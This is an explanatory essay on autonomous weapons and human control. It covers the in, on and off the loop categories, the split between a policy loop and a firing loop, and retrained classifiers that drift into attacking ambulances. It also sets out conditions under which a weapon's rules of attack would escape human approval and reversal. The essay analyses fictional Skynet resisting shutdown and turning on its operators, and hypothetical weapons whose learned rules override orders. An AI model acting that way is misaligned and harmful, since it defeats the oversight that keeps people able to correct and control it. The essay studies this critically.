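# Weapons that would set their own moral norms: the "beyond the human loop" scenario and how remote it is

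## Human control of weapons and the idea of a weapon beyond it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and the ones in use follow rules that people wrote, such as firing on anything that flies toward a ship above a set speed or exploding under anything above a set weight. Some writers have imagined a weapon that would make or change its own rules about whom it may attack, without human approval. The usual illustration is Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

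The opening definition is essentially the one the US Department of Defense uses. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars use versions of it. A UN expert group agreed on similar wording in 2026, though no single definition is universally accepted.

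The definition is broad enough that a weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines among the weapons that do. They add that, read literally, the definition also covers combat dogs, the bats that American researchers hoped to load with incendiary devices in the Second World War, and arguably human soldiers, so they would limit the term to "machine-based" systems. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires by remote control falls outside the definition.

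The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, but may still have described the kind of target it should strike. The *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft of the UN expert group's conclusions, stated explicitly that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

### In, on and off the loop

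Writers on military robots sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the sequence from finding a target to firing at it.

A human is in the loop when a weapon cannot attack until someone approves. Welsh, writing in The Conversation, gives the example of the American Patriot anti-missile system, which selects a target using rules its programmers entered, then waits for an operator to press a button to confirm.

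A human is on the loop when a weapon will attack by itself but someone can stop it. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles, can work this way. Once active, it selects and engages targets unless the operator presses an abort button. The earliest model went aboard a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012).

With a mine, the human is "off the loop", or "out of the loop" as Human Rights Watch and others write. The mine explodes without anyone confirming it, and no one can call it off. Mines are among the oldest and simplest autonomous weapons, and a weapon needs no intelligence to operate off the loop. Welsh notes that the Confederates laid mines on land and at sea during the American Civil War.

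The main reason for moving a human from in the loop to on the loop is speed. An incoming anti-ship missile may leave a person too little time to assess it and respond. Militaries also value weapons that need fewer people and put fewer of their own soldiers in danger. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) shows that American policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to common belief.

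### Where the categories blur

Suppose a commander switches on a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. The gun selects its own targets and nobody approves the shots, but the commander can switch it off. Does that ability put a human on the loop?

Reitinger, in *Warfare*, an entry for an encyclopedia of artificial intelligence and law, uses this case to argue that being on the loop differs from being off it by degree. He still places the gun off the loop because, after activation, it both selects and engages targets. But if "on the loop" means that a human can stop the weapon, the classification depends on what the human is doing. The same gun is on the loop if a guard watches the area on a screen with a hand near the switch, but off the loop if a commander turned it on and went to bed.

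Having enough time to override a weapon matters as much as having a switch to do it. The US Army has a land-based relative of Phalanx, known as C-RAM, that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who said that operators have half a second to override it and that few would challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A formal veto of this kind may give the operator very little control. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if human supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

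Experts therefore classify the same weapon differently. Welsh calls Phalanx an on-the-loop weapon, while Reitinger calls it out-of-the-loop. Human Rights Watch, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classed it as "automatic", a step short of full autonomy. Sharkey calls a robot automatic if it runs through a programmed sequence or works in a structured setting, and autonomous if it adjusts to an open and unstructured one. Experts also disagree about Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. According to Human Rights Watch, an operator must give the command to fire almost at once for the interception to work, but Reitinger groups Iron Dome with Phalanx as an out-of-the-loop weapon.

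Changing a weapon's operating mode can move it from one category to another. In 2010, South Korea installed the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot, along its border with North Korea for testing. Its sensors could detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and soldiers would then speak to the person and decide whether to fire. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also cited a report in an engineering journal that it had an automatic mode that could make the decision.

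People can also disagree about where the last human decision occurs. Harpy, an Israeli missile, circles over an area for hours until it detects an enemy radar, then destroys it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) treats the launch as the last human decision, after which no one makes a targeting judgement. The manufacturer told him that there was always a man in the loop when its systems acquired targets, but its promotional material described a missile that found and attacked radars autonomously.

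American policy has a further category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only those targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that it is unclear how the Department of Defense reads the word "groups". A broad reading would let a weapon make many of the choices itself. Saxon concludes that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is becoming "a distinction without a difference". That may go too far, since a Patriot crew can still prevent an attack by not pressing the button, while someone who has laid a mine has no such control. But the three categories describe how people use a weapon on a given day better than they describe the weapon itself. They also concern only the approval of attacks, not who wrote the rules by which the weapon picks its targets.

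### The law of attack and rules of engagement

Whoever writes those rules starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which binds the parties to a conflict whatever weapons they use.

Under the duty of distinction, a basic rule of international humanitarian law, those who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may direct the attack only at combatants and military objects. This is difficult for a machine because the difference may depend on what someone intends. Human Rights Watch gives the example of telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter.

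Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful military target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The two have no common unit of measurement, so comparing them requires judgement about the particular case.

Both duties require the attacker to have some idea of what the weapon will do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore urges states to keep a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about civilians and also about wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom IHL protects because they are no longer fighting.

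Rules of engagement are a state's or commander's orders to its own forces about when, where, against whom and with how much force they may act. They are often stricter than the law of war. For example, a patrol may have orders to shoot only if someone shoots at it first, although the law would let it attack enemy soldiers on sight. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) lists the rules separately from the law of war and requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow both.

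Commanders can loosen or tighten rules of engagement during a campaign. The change binds the troops because someone with the authority to make it did so, and that person can be held accountable for it. An Italian air force general told Saxon that when a pilot drops a bomb, the pilot's superiors and whoever approved the mission must make sure that the target is the right one and that hitting it breaks neither IHL nor the rules of engagement. If the imagined weapon changed its own rules of attack, no such person would have authorized the change or be accountable for it.

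### Skynet

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains how the war between humans and machines began. The American military had built a network of defence computers and trusted it to run everything. The network came to treat all humans as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided to exterminate them.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence, with humans removed from the decisions. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

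The story combines several things that can occur separately. Humans chose to remove themselves from the decisions before anything went wrong. Until then, Skynet was an extreme case of a weapon off the loop. Fast learning need not be dangerous either, since a system could become much better at defending the United States and still have the same enemies. Skynet differs from other weapons off the loop because it changed who counts as an enemy. It attacks Americans because it has a new rule that nobody approved, not because its sensors mistook them for Russians.

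One can describe a weapon whose list of permitted targets changes without any human decision and leave open whether the weapon is aware of anything. In the films, self-awareness comes first and leads to the new rule, along with something like a wish to survive, but the screenwriters assumed that link.

### "A loop of its own"

Reitinger places such machines at the top of his hierarchy of loops, in a fourth category that he describes as "a loop of its own". The category just below it contains weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A machine in the fourth category can do this too, but also has "something akin to moral agency". His examples are a machine that debates the merits of its actions with logical reasoning and one that seems to express free will.

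Reitinger wants the category because of the question of who is responsible when a weapon does wrong. When a sentry gun kills the wrong person, a court can at least start with whoever turned it on. But if a machine did wrong of its own accord, Reitinger asks why anyone but the machine should answer for it. He thinks the question is unnecessary for now, since no fourth-category weapon exists and even artificial general intelligence might not qualify. The entry appeared online in 2026, but Reitinger consulted its web sources in June 2024, so his picture of current AI may be older than the publication date suggests.

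This definition is loose. "Akin to" and "seeming to" leave it unclear whether the machine must have moral agency or only behave as though it did. The difference matters because a language model can already argue for and against almost any action on request. If debating the merits were enough, a weapon with a language model attached would have a loop of its own, which is surely not what Reitinger means. The definition also does not mention rules of attack. A machine might reason at length about its orders and then follow them exactly, while a much simpler one might gradually start attacking people nobody had told it to attack.

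Welsh, by contrast, defines Skynet as a robot with no humans involved in making its targeting rules or in firing, whatever its moral capacities.

A weapon that sets its own moral norms is also easy to confuse with one that can change its own "transition rules", which in computing determine how a system passes from one internal state to the next. Lundgren and Wood discuss a definition that Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022, on which an autonomous weapon may have some ability to make such changes. A missile that adjusted its steering program in flight might change a transition rule and still pursue the radar its operators intended.

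The phrase "beyond the loop" is also ambiguous, and neither Reitinger nor Welsh uses it. Some authors apply it to any weapon that operates without supervision, which would include the landmines of the past century and a half. In the narrower sense, illustrated by Skynet, a weapon beyond the human loop makes or changes its own rules about whom it may attack, without human approval. This definition leaves open whether such a weapon would need moral norms of its own, or whether it is enough that its targets change without a person changing them. It also leaves open whether any such weapon is close to being built.

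## Who writes the targeting rules: the policy loop and the firing loop

When writers describe a human as in, on or off the loop, they usually mean the decision to fire. Sean Welsh, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argued in early 2016 that the same three positions apply to an earlier decision about what the weapon may attack.

Welsh's article in The Conversation responded to a debate at the World Economic Forum, where Sir Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had said it would be a bad idea to build machines that decided "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". Most discussion of autonomous weapons at the time focused instead on whether a human confirms the shot. Welsh distinguished the policy loop, in which someone or something makes the rules on whom, where and how to attack, from the firing loop, in which the weapon then applies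 those rules to what its sensors detect.

Welsh suggests that humans can be in, on or off either loop. He does not define the three positions for the policy loop, but they are easy to adapt from the firing loop. A human is in the policy loop if no targeting rule takes effect until a person has written or approved it. A human is on the loop if a machine's new rule takes effect unless a person vetoes it, and off the loop if nobody can stop the rule from taking effect.

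People can control the rules and still write immoral ones. At the same debate, the AI researcher Stuart Russell described a swarm of small armed drones sent to kill a particular group of people. In Welsh's version, tens of millions of them hunt every man of a certain age in a certain city. No person would authorize each killing, but the swarm would be under full human policy control because a person would have chosen the victims.

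International talks have mostly focused on the firing loop. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) looks back on a dozen years of UN negotiations and describes a debate that is still about weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

### Define, select and engage

Welsh (2019) later recast the two loops as three functions in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, which defines them for use in a proposed treaty. Defining targets means deciding what classes of object the weapon will attack. Selecting a target means sensing an object, confirming that it meets the criteria and aiming at it. Engaging it means firing or otherwise using force. Defining belongs to the policy loop, and selecting and engaging belong to the firing loop.

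*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues, 2021), a textbook that Welsh co-wrote, uses the same scheme. A weapon counts as autonomous in whichever of the three functions the weapon performs without an operator. One example is the Patriot, which needs an operator to confirm a launch but not to select the target. Once launched, the missile flies too fast for anyone to control. According to the textbook, many existing weapons could select or engage targets without an operator, but none could decide what classes of object to attack.

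The usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't specify whether a person defined its targets, so it covers both a landmine and Skynet, even though a person defined the targets only for the landmine.

"Autonomous" also means different things to different professions. Arkin explains in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that roboticists use the word for handing decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance, while philosophers take it to imply moral agency and free will. Welsh identifies a further meaning, which he calls more "visionary", in which a future AI can create or discover the rules it then carries out. A machine could have that ability without free will.

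Welsh reserves "fully autonomous" for a weapon that defines, selects and engages targets with no human involved. Human Rights Watch uses the phrase more broadly, so two people can agree on all the facts about existing weapons and still disagree about whether any are fully autonomous.

In the 2019 paper, Welsh also distinguishes rule-following systems from rule-initiating ones. Humans set both the goals and the targeting rules of a rule-following system. A rule-initiating system might find its targeting rules in its training data or, "more ominously" for Welsh, adopt goals that no human gave it. He thinks there is a case for calling such systems "beyond" meaningful human control, which is as close as he comes to the phrase "beyond the human loop".

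### Patriot, Phalanx, mines and Skynet

Crossing the two loops gives nine combinations. Welsh's own examples fill four of them, and Harpy, the radar-hunting missile, shares a cell with mines.

| | Human in the firing loop | Human on the firing loop | Human off the firing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human in the policy loop** | Patriot | Phalanx, once activated | Mines, Harpy |
| **Human on the policy loop** | No example | No example | No example |
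| **Human off the policy loop** | No example | No example | Skynet (fictional) |

All the real weapons are in the top row, and some can move between columns. Phalanx belongs to a family of ship-defence guns used by the United States and more than two dozen other militaries. Horowitz (2016) notes that many versions have an automatic mode but normally work with a human operator identifying targets. Switching modes changes the gun's column but not its row, because the rules about what counts as an incoming missile are the same in both modes.

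Mines are the extreme case, with the human off the firing loop. But an engineer chose the weight that sets off an anti-tank mine, and a commander chose the field. The mine cannot lower that weight or add tractors to its list of targets. If a heavy tractor sets it off and the farmer dies, the cause is a bad rule made by a human.

This is why the Skynet scenario involves more than greater autonomy. If engineers gave the mine wheels, a camera and a ten-year battery, it would need people far less and be much more frightening, but it would stay in the same cell as long as people had given it its targets.

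The reverse can happen too. A machine could draw up its own list of enemies but need an operator's approval before every shot. It would have less freedom to fire than a mine from the American Civil War, yet it would belong in the bottom row. The operator could refuse to shoot anyone who should not be on the list, so control over firing would make up for some of the missing control over policy, whereas in Skynet's cell humans control neither.

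A widely used scale of human control over weapons has no level for a weapon that would set its own goals. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, presents five levels adapted from Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a human selects the targets and starts every attack. At the lowest, a program selects targets and attacks with no further human involvement, but it follows goals that were fixed when people planned the mission or activated the weapon.

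### Targets that people list and targets that people teach

Weapons whose targeting rules someone typed in or built into a fuse seem to clearly belong in the top row. Other ways of telling a weapon what to attack are harder to classify.

Suppose technicians load a missile with a target library containing the radar signals of enemy air defences, and the missile circles until it detects a match. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes this general arrangement, in which a human limits the choice of targets beforehand and the weapon selects the specific one. If the technicians included a signal that a civilian airport also uses, the mistake would be in a rule written by humans, and an investigator could find it by inspecting the library.

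Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object to relying on the library alone, because they consider it too permissive to count planning as sufficient human control, especially when the weapon searches for targets of opportunity among civilians. But they accept that humans have in effect already made the targeting decisions when a weapon attacks military objectives that planners knew about and mapped in advance. Their objection is that control of policy is not always enough, which is a separate question from whether humans have it.

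It is less clear that people write the targeting rules when a weapon uses a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. Suppose analysts label 100,000 photographs as "tank" or "not a tank", and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The result is a boundary between what the weapon will treat as a tank and what it will not. Nobody wrote that boundary, and nobody can read it off the numbers, so it is unclear whether it counts as a rule and, if so, who made it.

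One answer is that the classifier's boundary is the rule, because it determines what the weapon attacks. If so, every weapon that relies on a trained classifier already defines its own targets, and Bartneck and colleagues were wrong to say in 2021 that none did.

Engineers who test a targeting classifier treat "attack tanks" as the rule, and the boundary the classifier draws between tanks and other objects as an imperfect way of carrying it out. Before putting the classifier into use, they test it on photographs it did not see in training and count how often it disagrees with the labels. If it calls three buses tanks, they record three errors. They could not do so if the boundary were itself the rule, because anything inside it would be a permitted target by definition. A gunner who mistakes a bus for a tank in fog likewise makes an error under the existing rules of engagement.

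Rules that people write by hand have the same kind of gap. The engineer who designed the anti-tank mine wanted it to destroy tanks but settled for a trigger based on weight. That rule is at least easy to understand, so anyone can work out that a loaded lorry will set off the mine. With a classifier, people have to discover such cases by testing, and they may not think of the right tests. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that deliberate attempts to fool systems built with deep learning, the method behind most modern classifiers, have produced strange errors that a human operator would easily have avoided.

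The defence works well for tanks, because people agree about what a tank is, but much less well for "fighter" or "threat". Bartneck and colleagues write that machines still have difficulty telling peaceful behaviour from fighting, and people often disagree about it too. Suppose an army trains a classifier on recordings of past patrols and labels each person in them by whether the soldiers opened fire. The labels record what frightened or angry soldiers did, and no one has written down what they should have done. If the classifier then marks men who run away from drones as hostile, the training has settled a policy question that people had left open, and one officer may call the result an error while another calls it a useful discovery.

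Whether a trained boundary implements a human rule depends on whether people have a separate standard by which they could judge it wrong. They have such a standard for tanks, but they may have only part of one for hostile intent, and training supplies the rest.

Welsh's definitions could place the classifier in either loop. He lists "classify" among the tasks involved in selecting a target, which would put the classifier in the firing loop. But he also writes that a rule-initiating system might discover targeting rules in training data, which sounds much like what a classifier does. He resolves this by giving more weight to who approves the rules than to who writes them. Whether the rules come from machine learning or a programmer, a human who reviews and approves them has accepted them, much as a government minister becomes responsible for regulations that civil servants drafted.

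### When the machine proposes and the commander signs

If human approval of the rules is enough to keep a human in the policy loop, a machine can write them. Welsh's civilian example is a climate model that recommends policies for people to accept or reject. His military example is a stealth aircraft that flies without radio contact and gets its rules of engagement from a "strategic AI" at headquarters. Officers would inspect the rules before take-off, but no one would approve the shots. Welsh says a human is still in the "wider loop", a term from a 2015 Dutch advisory report for a loop that includes defining target classes as well as selecting and engaging targets. He expects that many people would bitterly oppose the aircraft, but it belongs in the same cell as mines, with a human in the policy loop and none in the firing loop.

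How well officers can judge a proposed targeting rule depends on how the system presents it. Suppose the system detects that a certain model of pickup truck tends to appear shortly before rocket attacks, and proposes adding such trucks to the target list. If the proposal reads "pickup trucks carrying launch rails", a commander can ask how many farmers own something similar. If it consists of a few hundred images and a score, the commander can look at the images but cannot tell what else the system would match to them. Welsh wants people to be able to understand a weapon's targeting policy before they activate the weapon, and admits that this is a serious difficulty for "inscrutable" learning systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini would write a similar requirement into law, giving operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and an account of why it recommends an attack.

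Suppose the system proposes 300 new target classes in a morning and the commander approves them all in an hour. That allows twelve seconds for each, most of it spent signing the approval. A human is formally in the policy loop, since no rule took effect without approval, but in practice the machine has rewritten the list of people and things that the weapon may attack.

The same problem arises in the firing loop. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US delegation to the UN talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement, even with control over every part of the weapon. Human Rights Watch holds that supervision can be so limited that a weapon is effectively out of the loop. If so, it is hard to see why a commander who does not read the rules should count as being in the policy loop.

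An operator defending a base against rockets has half a second to decide because the rocket is already on its way, but rules of attack rarely have to be ready that fast. So if a commander does not read them, superiors have usually given the commander too many rules or too few staff, and an army could fix either. More is also at stake in each approval, because a commander who approves a target class by reflex permits every attack the weapon later makes on anything in that class, rather than one shot that may kill the people at one place.

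A signature leaves a named person who can be held to account after an attack, whereas Skynet's new rule had no human author or approver. But only judgement before the attack would have kept the farmers' trucks off the list. A commander who signs without reading is therefore best described as in the policy loop for assigning blame but not for exercising control. That commander could still start reading tomorrow, or refuse to sign. Skynet's operators had no such option once they could no longer shut it down.

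### Does machine learning dissolve the distinction?

The distinction between the two loops arguably applies only to an older kind of machine. Programmers typed in Patriot's targeting rules, so people can print them out, argue about them and check whether the system applied them. A neural network trained to go straight from a camera image to a recommendation to attack contains no such list of rules. The same learned weights determine both what kind of thing is a target and whether a particular thing is one. An officer asked to approve the policy can approve only how the network behaved in tests, which is evidence about firing decisions.

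The terms were ambiguous even before machine learning. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* includes Heather Roff's objection that "select" and "engage" in the Pentagon's definition are open to interpretation. The line between defining and selecting is also unclear. "Armed men" is a class of target and "that man" is a target, but "armed men on this road this morning" could be either. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" does not settle such cases, because the Pentagon explains it only as a "discrete group of potential targets", according to Just Security. A weapon that decides who is in the group is selecting targets, and if it also decides how broad the group is, it has begun to define the class.

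Weapons that kept learning in use would be the hardest to fit into this division between loops. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, notes that some systems may be able to adjust themselves through learning. If each engagement shifted the targeting boundary a little, there would be no point at which rule-making ended and firing began, and no finished rule for anyone to sign. Lundgren and Wood argue that a system able to alter its own program in real time almost certainly could not pass the testing that a lawful weapon needs. They may well be right, and that is a reason for armies not to use such a weapon, but it does not settle which loop the weapon's changes would belong to.

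Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes the best case for keeping the distinction, using the example of his office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and lets it run the heating. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that uses machine learning to estimate how warm he feels, allowing for sunlight and thick sweaters, and adjusts the room to feel like 72. He cannot understand how it works, and he can change the setting only early in the morning, which leaves him off the loop for the rest of the day. He still thinks the thermostat is under his control. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and finds the room too cold, Wood is at fault for forgetting, and the thermostat did what he had set it to do.

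Wood draws the same conclusion about weapons. People can limit where and when a weapon operates and what it may target, and they decide separately whether to launch it. These limits are a form of control even if no one can reach the weapon afterwards. He calls a system used in this way "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading". *Meaningful human command* (2023) takes a similar approach with "advance control directives", commands that people give before the weapon is in use. Wood also argues that an operator who has to press the button may not have meaningful control, because they may not understand the machine or the situation well enough.

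The thermostat learns a great deal, but it never chooses a new temperature. A weapon's two loops separate learning from goal-setting in the same way. A missile that gets better at recognising a radar is like the thermostat learning about sweaters, while one that started attacking radio stations would be like a thermostat that changed its own setting. People can draw this distinction even if no one can read the missile's internal numbers, as long as they know what they asked for and can tell when they have got something else. Limits on place and time also help, because simple code outside the trained part can enforce them. Such code can restrict a missile's attacks to a marked area and a set hour, however obscure its classifier is.

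Wood's argument is weaker where the setting is vague. "Seventy-two degrees" leaves little to interpret, but a machine told to "attack anyone who poses a threat" has to interpret nearly all of the instruction, and so partly sets the policy itself. Wood also assumes that the people who build and use the weapons are trying to obey the law. Miller would not accept Wood's conclusion in any case, since he wants weapons with humans out of the loop prohibited. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject full autonomy after activation, and they treat learned decision-making as a strong reason for closer human control of each attack. That is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can read, because an operator who sees each target can catch mistakes that a reviewer of the policy could not.

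Machine learning therefore blurs the distinction most where the human instruction was already unclear, and less where the target is something like a tank or a radar. In either case, it is more useful to ask whether the set of permitted targets has changed since a person last considered it. Once engineers stop training a classifier, its boundary is fixed, and people can keep testing it even if the boundary is obscure. Retraining moves the boundary. Suppose engineers update a classifier every month with recordings from the latest fighting, and after the fourth update it starts to mark ambulances as military vehicles because the enemy has been using some to carry ammunition. The engineers think they have improved its accuracy, and the commander thinks the rules approved in January still apply. Without anyone having decided that it should, the weapon now attacks ambulances, which the law specially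 protects.

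## What it would mean for a weapon to have moral norms of its own

If a weapon's retrained classifier starts to mark ambulances as military vehicles, the weapon starts attacking them, but few people would say that it now considers this right. People use the word "norm" both for a pattern of behaviour and for the standards behind a soldier's conscience, so they can agree on everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it has norms of its own.

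### From habits to moral norms

A behavioural regularity is anything a system reliably does, whatever the cause. A sentry robot might fire more often at dusk because its camera works badly in low light. Nobody intended this, and it serves no purpose. Eason (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds a little autonomy even in a crossbow, because a gust of wind can carry the bolt off target. Wind can make the bolt hit a bystander, but it does not change anyone's rule about bystanders.

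An objective is a result that a system works towards, adjusting its behaviour as circumstances change. A missile with the objective of destroying a radar might fly round a hill to reach it. The objective alone does not determine whether the missile may attack a radar beside a school.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because the others do. Transport pilots might fly north at one altitude and south at another to avoid collisions. If the others swapped altitudes, each pilot would swap too, without feeling guilty.

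An enforced social norm is a rule that members of a group back with penalties. Such a norm can be morally terrible. For example, soldiers in a platoon may have a rule against reporting each other's crimes and may shun anyone who breaks it.

A moral norm is a standard of right conduct that an agent treats as binding and uses to judge its own acts and those of others. A soldier has one if he refuses to shoot prisoners, thinks his comrades did wrong when they shot theirs, and would be ashamed to have joined in. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as being about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense", so they cannot be reduced to claims about what is useful or customary. For example, a soldier who spares prisoners only to save ammunition is not making a moral judgement.

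All five can produce the same behaviour. If a robot never fires at prisoners, one way to find out why is to change the circumstances. If it starts shooting prisoners who have no intelligence to offer, it may have been serving an objective. If it starts when the enemy does, it was following a convention. If it starts when no other unit can detect what it does, only the threat of a penalty was holding it back. If it starts when the prisoners wear an unfamiliar uniform, its restraint was an accident of its training.

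A moral norm should survive all these changes, though people sometimes give way under pressure even when their moral norms are sincere. A ban a programmer wrote would survive the changes too, so passing the test doesn't establish whose norm it is. When researchers report that groups of AI agents developed norms nobody designed, there is also the question of which of the five they found, since "norm" often refers to a convention.

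### When a norm would be the weapon's own

A weapon would have norms of its own, beyond human oversight, if its rules of attack met four conditions:

1. No human wrote or approved the rule.
2. The rule persists from one mission to the next.
3. The rule guides the weapon's actions even when it conflicts with orders.
4. Humans cannot see the change, or can see it but cannot reverse it.

The first condition mentions approval because a commander who knowingly accepts a rule that a machine proposed has adopted it. The requirement that a rule persist excludes malfunctions, such as a drone that attacks a bus after a power surge but works normally once someone restarts it.

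The condition about orders excludes rules that a human order can override. Suppose the commander of the drones attacking ambulances marks a hospital's vehicles as off limits. If the drones then spare those vehicles, human orders still take priority over what the classifier learned. The learned rule has displaced the order if the drones keep attacking them, mission after mission.

A rule that meets the first three conditions is the weapon's own, but it may still be subject to human oversight. Engineers who notice the attacks on ambulances can load last month's version of the classifier. They might also undo the change unknowingly if they reinstall the old software for another reason.

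On a functional reading, these conditions are enough for a weapon to have moral norms of its own. Its effective rules of attack have changed without human approval. Even a regular pattern of behaviour can qualify as a norm, regardless of what the weapon understands. Investigators could check each condition by looking at what the weapon does and what people did or can do, without settling whether it has a mind.

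On the moral-agency reading, the weapon must also hold and revise moral norms for reasons, as a moral agent does. It would have to treat a standard as binding, use it to judge itself and others, and be able to change it for a reason, such as the fact that the people in front of it can no longer fight. If machines never become moral agents, this version will never happen, but the functional version still could.

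A robot could be a moral agent and still be under human oversight. It might refuse orders openly, explain why, and let engineers reprogram it the next day. It could still have moral norms of its own, just as a conscript can have a conscience even though the army can imprison him.

### Skynet's four features

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet has command authority, learns, is self-aware and resists shutdown. People discussing Skynet usually group these traits together, but a machine could have any one of them without having a moral norm.

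The humans who put Skynet in charge of strategic defence gave it command authority. They could have given the same authority to a much simpler computer that launched missiles whenever three radars all detected an attack. Such a computer would be extremely dangerous, but humans would have chosen its rule for when to attack.

Learning makes a system better at a particular task. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go well enough to beat the world's best players, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that it would be no help at chess. Learning also didn't give AlphaGo any view about whether winning was good.

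Self-awareness is closer to moral agency, because an agent cannot judge its own acts unless it can recognise them as its own. But a computer might know that it controls missiles and that its operators are about to cut the power without thinking it would be wrong for them to do so.

Designers can deliberately make a weapon resist shutdown. For example, they might make a missile ignore all signals after launch so that the enemy cannot send it a false command to abort. A system with any objective might also resist shutdown because it cannot achieve that objective while switched off.

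On the functional reading, Skynet clearly has its own norms. It decides without anyone's approval to treat humans as the enemy, keeps to that decision for decades, and attacks the people it was supposed to defend. Its operators can see that something has gone badly wrong but cannot reverse it.

The evidence for moral agency is much weaker. Skynet acts on an objective, its own survival, and a prediction that humans will try to destroy it. It would have a moral norm if it held that humanity deserved to die for its wars, or condemned another machine for sparing people, but the plot requires neither. Skynet, the usual example of a weapon that sets its own moral norms, may therefore not have any.

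### Norms that designers supply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an armed robot with a component that can stop it from attacking, which is almost the reverse of Skynet. When the robot's control system selects an attack, a separate program called the "ethical governor" checks it against rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it would break any of them. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) describes the general approach as adapting soldiers' rule books so that a program can use them to evaluate threats and decide how far to escalate force.

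A governor of this kind can block attacks but cannot add targets. If it is too strict, the robot holds fire when it could lawfully have attacked, and soldiers may die as a result.

Arkin claims only that his robot could behave better morally than the average human soldier, not that it would be morally perfect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* finds this plausible because American soldiers in Iraq, surveyed by US Army medical staff, reported committing or witnessing war crimes and not knowing what counted as one. If soldiers often break the rules out of fear or anger, a machine that has neither might break them less often.

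How well the governor works depends on its rules and the information it gets. Eason describes an armed drone that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It attacks because they have not raised their hands or shown a white flag, and its limited sensors detect nothing else that would count as surrender. A governor with the same criteria would allow the attack. The soldiers would die because people had defined surrender too narrowly, not because the drone had changed any rule.

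A veto is also of little help when every option breaks some duty. In the doctoral thesis *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh (2019) writes duties in a form of logic that a computer can process and settles clashes between them with a separate ranking of outcomes. The ranking places people's moral interests in six tiers: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. It combines a rough measure of how much is at stake with "lexical priority", the philosopher John Rawls's term for a strict order in which one kind of consideration comes before another, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

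A supply robot built this way might have a duty to deliver beer to the mess and a duty to help the injured. If it met a bleeding soldier on the way, it would stop to help, because it ranks basic physical needs above wants. No programmer needs to have anticipated that particular conflict, but a human wrote the ranking that settles it, so the norm is not the robot's own.

Welsh defined a set of test cases and then wrote moral code that could pass them. This method keeps the ranking open to inspection, so people who disagree can say which tier they would move. It would also keep a robot using the code well within human oversight, even if its decisions sometimes surprised its users.

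### Refusing an unlawful order

If a commander orders a robot to shoot prisoners and its ethical governor blocks the attack, the robot is following a rule that people wrote and can read or delete. The robot may look as though it has a conscience, because the rule persists across missions and overrides the commander's order. But the conflict is between two human instructions, the state's standing ban on killing prisoners and one commander's order that day. Similarly, an overloaded lift will not move when someone presses the button, and nobody takes this as evidence that it has a moral view.

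Bellaby thinks a soldier who refuses an order differs from a machine that refuses one. Soldiers can always refuse, and the army expects them to refuse an order that is ethically unjustified. Training and social pressure limit soldiers, but these limits "are not built into the very fabric of their being", as he thinks a machine's would be.

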